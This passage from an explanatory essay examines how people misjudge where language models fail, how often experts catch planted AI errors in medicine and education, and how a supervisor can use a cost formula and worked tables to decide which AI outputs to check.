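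Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect, using a statistical model of how people generalise to estimate what users would expect. When they gave equal weight to wrongly expecting success and wrongly expecting failure, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. When they weighted trusting a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as doubting a right one, expectations matched GPT-4's performance worst. They attribute this to the false confidence that larger models inspire.

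The difference behind this reversal is small. At the strictest setting, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. That setting puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so the scores imply that people gave each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Seeing one answer therefore gave people little idea of which other questions any of these models would fail. The score ignores how many questions a model fails, and GPT-4 failed fewer, so the result doesn't show that people who used GPT-4 would encounter more errors.

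People also expect AI to be more consistent across subjects than it is. In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, participants guessed a human or AI partner's scores in art history, video games, cities and maths, and two thirds of them saw the real score after each of 16 sets. The human and AI partners had similar accuracy, strengths and weaknesses, but participants expected an AI's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When an AI partner did badly overall, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After 16 sets, they still hadn't learnt how much the AI's accuracy varied between subjects.

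### Where intuition works

Within a single familiar task, human difficulty is a useful guide to where models fail, as Zhou and colleagues found with addition and anagrams. Experts' judgements can also help with more demanding work. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of natural science experiments more accurately on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to answer. The models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

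Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found no relationship between human difficulty and ChatGPT's success, probably because their problems came from many branches of school maths and ranged from fourth grade to the end of high school. Ranking such a mixture compares different tasks as well as easier and harder versions of the same task. Adding more carries to a sum makes it harder in one particular way, and may make it harder for a model too. There is less reason to expect people and models to find the same problem harder when one problem is about fractions and the other is about angles.

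Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A new user knows how people perform but almost nothing about the model, so human difficulty is a natural place to start. Someone who ignored it would have to learn about each task separately, which would take longer.

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' second human study could recognise hard questions but still frequently accepted wrong answers to them. They didn't reject models' answers more often as questions got harder, although the answers were wrong more often.

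### Why some wrong answers are easier to detect

In that study, participants, mostly non-experts, saw a question with a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or not an answer, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is marking a wrong answer as correct. Participants made it rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

The seven letters of "ngiotuq" have 5,040 possible orders, so solving the anagram may take a long search, but checking the answer "quoting" only requires crossing off seven letters and recognising the word. Checking remains manageable for longer words, which explains why the safe range was wider for anagrams. Checking an addition usually means doing it again, which most people can do reliably only when the numbers are short. An answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea is even harder to check, because the checker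 has to know or look up the other cities nearby.

How hard an item is to solve is therefore a poor measure of how hard its answer is to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an algorithm when they find its output harder to check independently. Explanations of the output don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

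### How many errors experts catch

Experienced supervisors catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

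In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. When they missed an error, they didn't necessarily adopt it, since they rarely changed the ratings they had already given. The radiologists could see the AI's suggestion when they gave their ratings. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's may therefore help experts avoid adopting its errors, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

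Doctors in one experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to arouse suspicion. They found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors of each kind, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which summarises studies of how well people check clinical notes. In another of these studies, clinicians who had the source document beside the note found 50.4% of omissions. The two studies used different notes and errors, so the source document may not fully explain the better result.

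Some of the evidence is encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. Many of the invented details were mild, and some concerned facts that a doctor could look up, such as the patient's sex. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports mixed effects among 46 doctors who answered dermatology questions with a model's help. A supervisor can therefore benefit from AI on average and still accept many of its mistakes.

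### How to divide the effort of checking

Suppose a supervisor receives 1,000 outputs: 900 look easy and fail 2% of the time, and 100 look hard and fail 15% of the time. The easy-looking outputs contain 18 errors and the hard-looking ones contain 15. Checking only the hard-looking outputs finds at most 15 of the 33 errors, or 45%.

Intuition is still the right guide if the supervisor has time for only 100 checks. Spending them on the hard outputs finds up to 15 errors, whereas choosing outputs at random finds about 3. The next 100 checks would find only 2 more, since all the remaining outputs are easy. Whether to make them depends on what a missed error costs. A check is worth making when

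*p* × *d* × *M* > 1

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, and *M* is the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a check. If checks catch every error, it pays to check a hard output once a missed error costs more than about 7 checks, and an easy one once it costs more than 50. The table gives the total cost of three policies, counting both the checks and the errors they miss, with one check as the unit:

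| Cost of a missed error | Check nothing | Check only the hard outputs | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 660 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 1,900 | 1,000 |

It may be best to check nothing if the outputs are drafts that someone else will review. If they are drug doses, the supervisor should check even the easy ones, although 98% of those are right.

The best policy also changes as the model improves, and it matters where the improvement comes:

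| Failure rate, easy outputs | Failure rate, hard outputs | Total errors | Share found by checking only the hard outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 33 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 15% | 16.8 | 89% |
| 2% | 3% | 21 | 14% |

In the second row, the model has become more reliable on easy work, and the supervisor can safely concentrate on the hard outputs unless missing an error is worse than having to do 500 checks. In the third, the model has improved only on hard work. It makes fewer errors than before, but checking the hard outputs is now barely better than checking outputs at random.

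A supervisor who checks only the hard outputs can't tell the first two cases apart, because they differ only in how often the easy outputs fail. In the third case, the supervisor would find 3 errors instead of 15 and might conclude that little is going wrong, although 18 errors remain among the easy outputs. The supervisor can remedy poor prediction by checking a random sample of easy outputs to measure their failure rate. A sample of 150 would contain three errors on average if the easy outputs fail 2% of the time, but usually none if they fail 0.2% of the time. If enough of the model's past results exist, predictors fitted to them can then help choose which outputs to check.

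These calculations assume that every check succeeds. At the rates in *EduPanel*, where experts caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments, checking all 1,000 outputs would find 14 or 15 of the 33 errors and raise about 97 false alarms. A supervisor who checked only the 100 hard outputs but caught every error in them would find just as many errors. Better prediction can't make up for a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer after checking it. Reviewers need answers that are easier to check, for example with the source document alongside. A supervisor can test whether such changes work by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.
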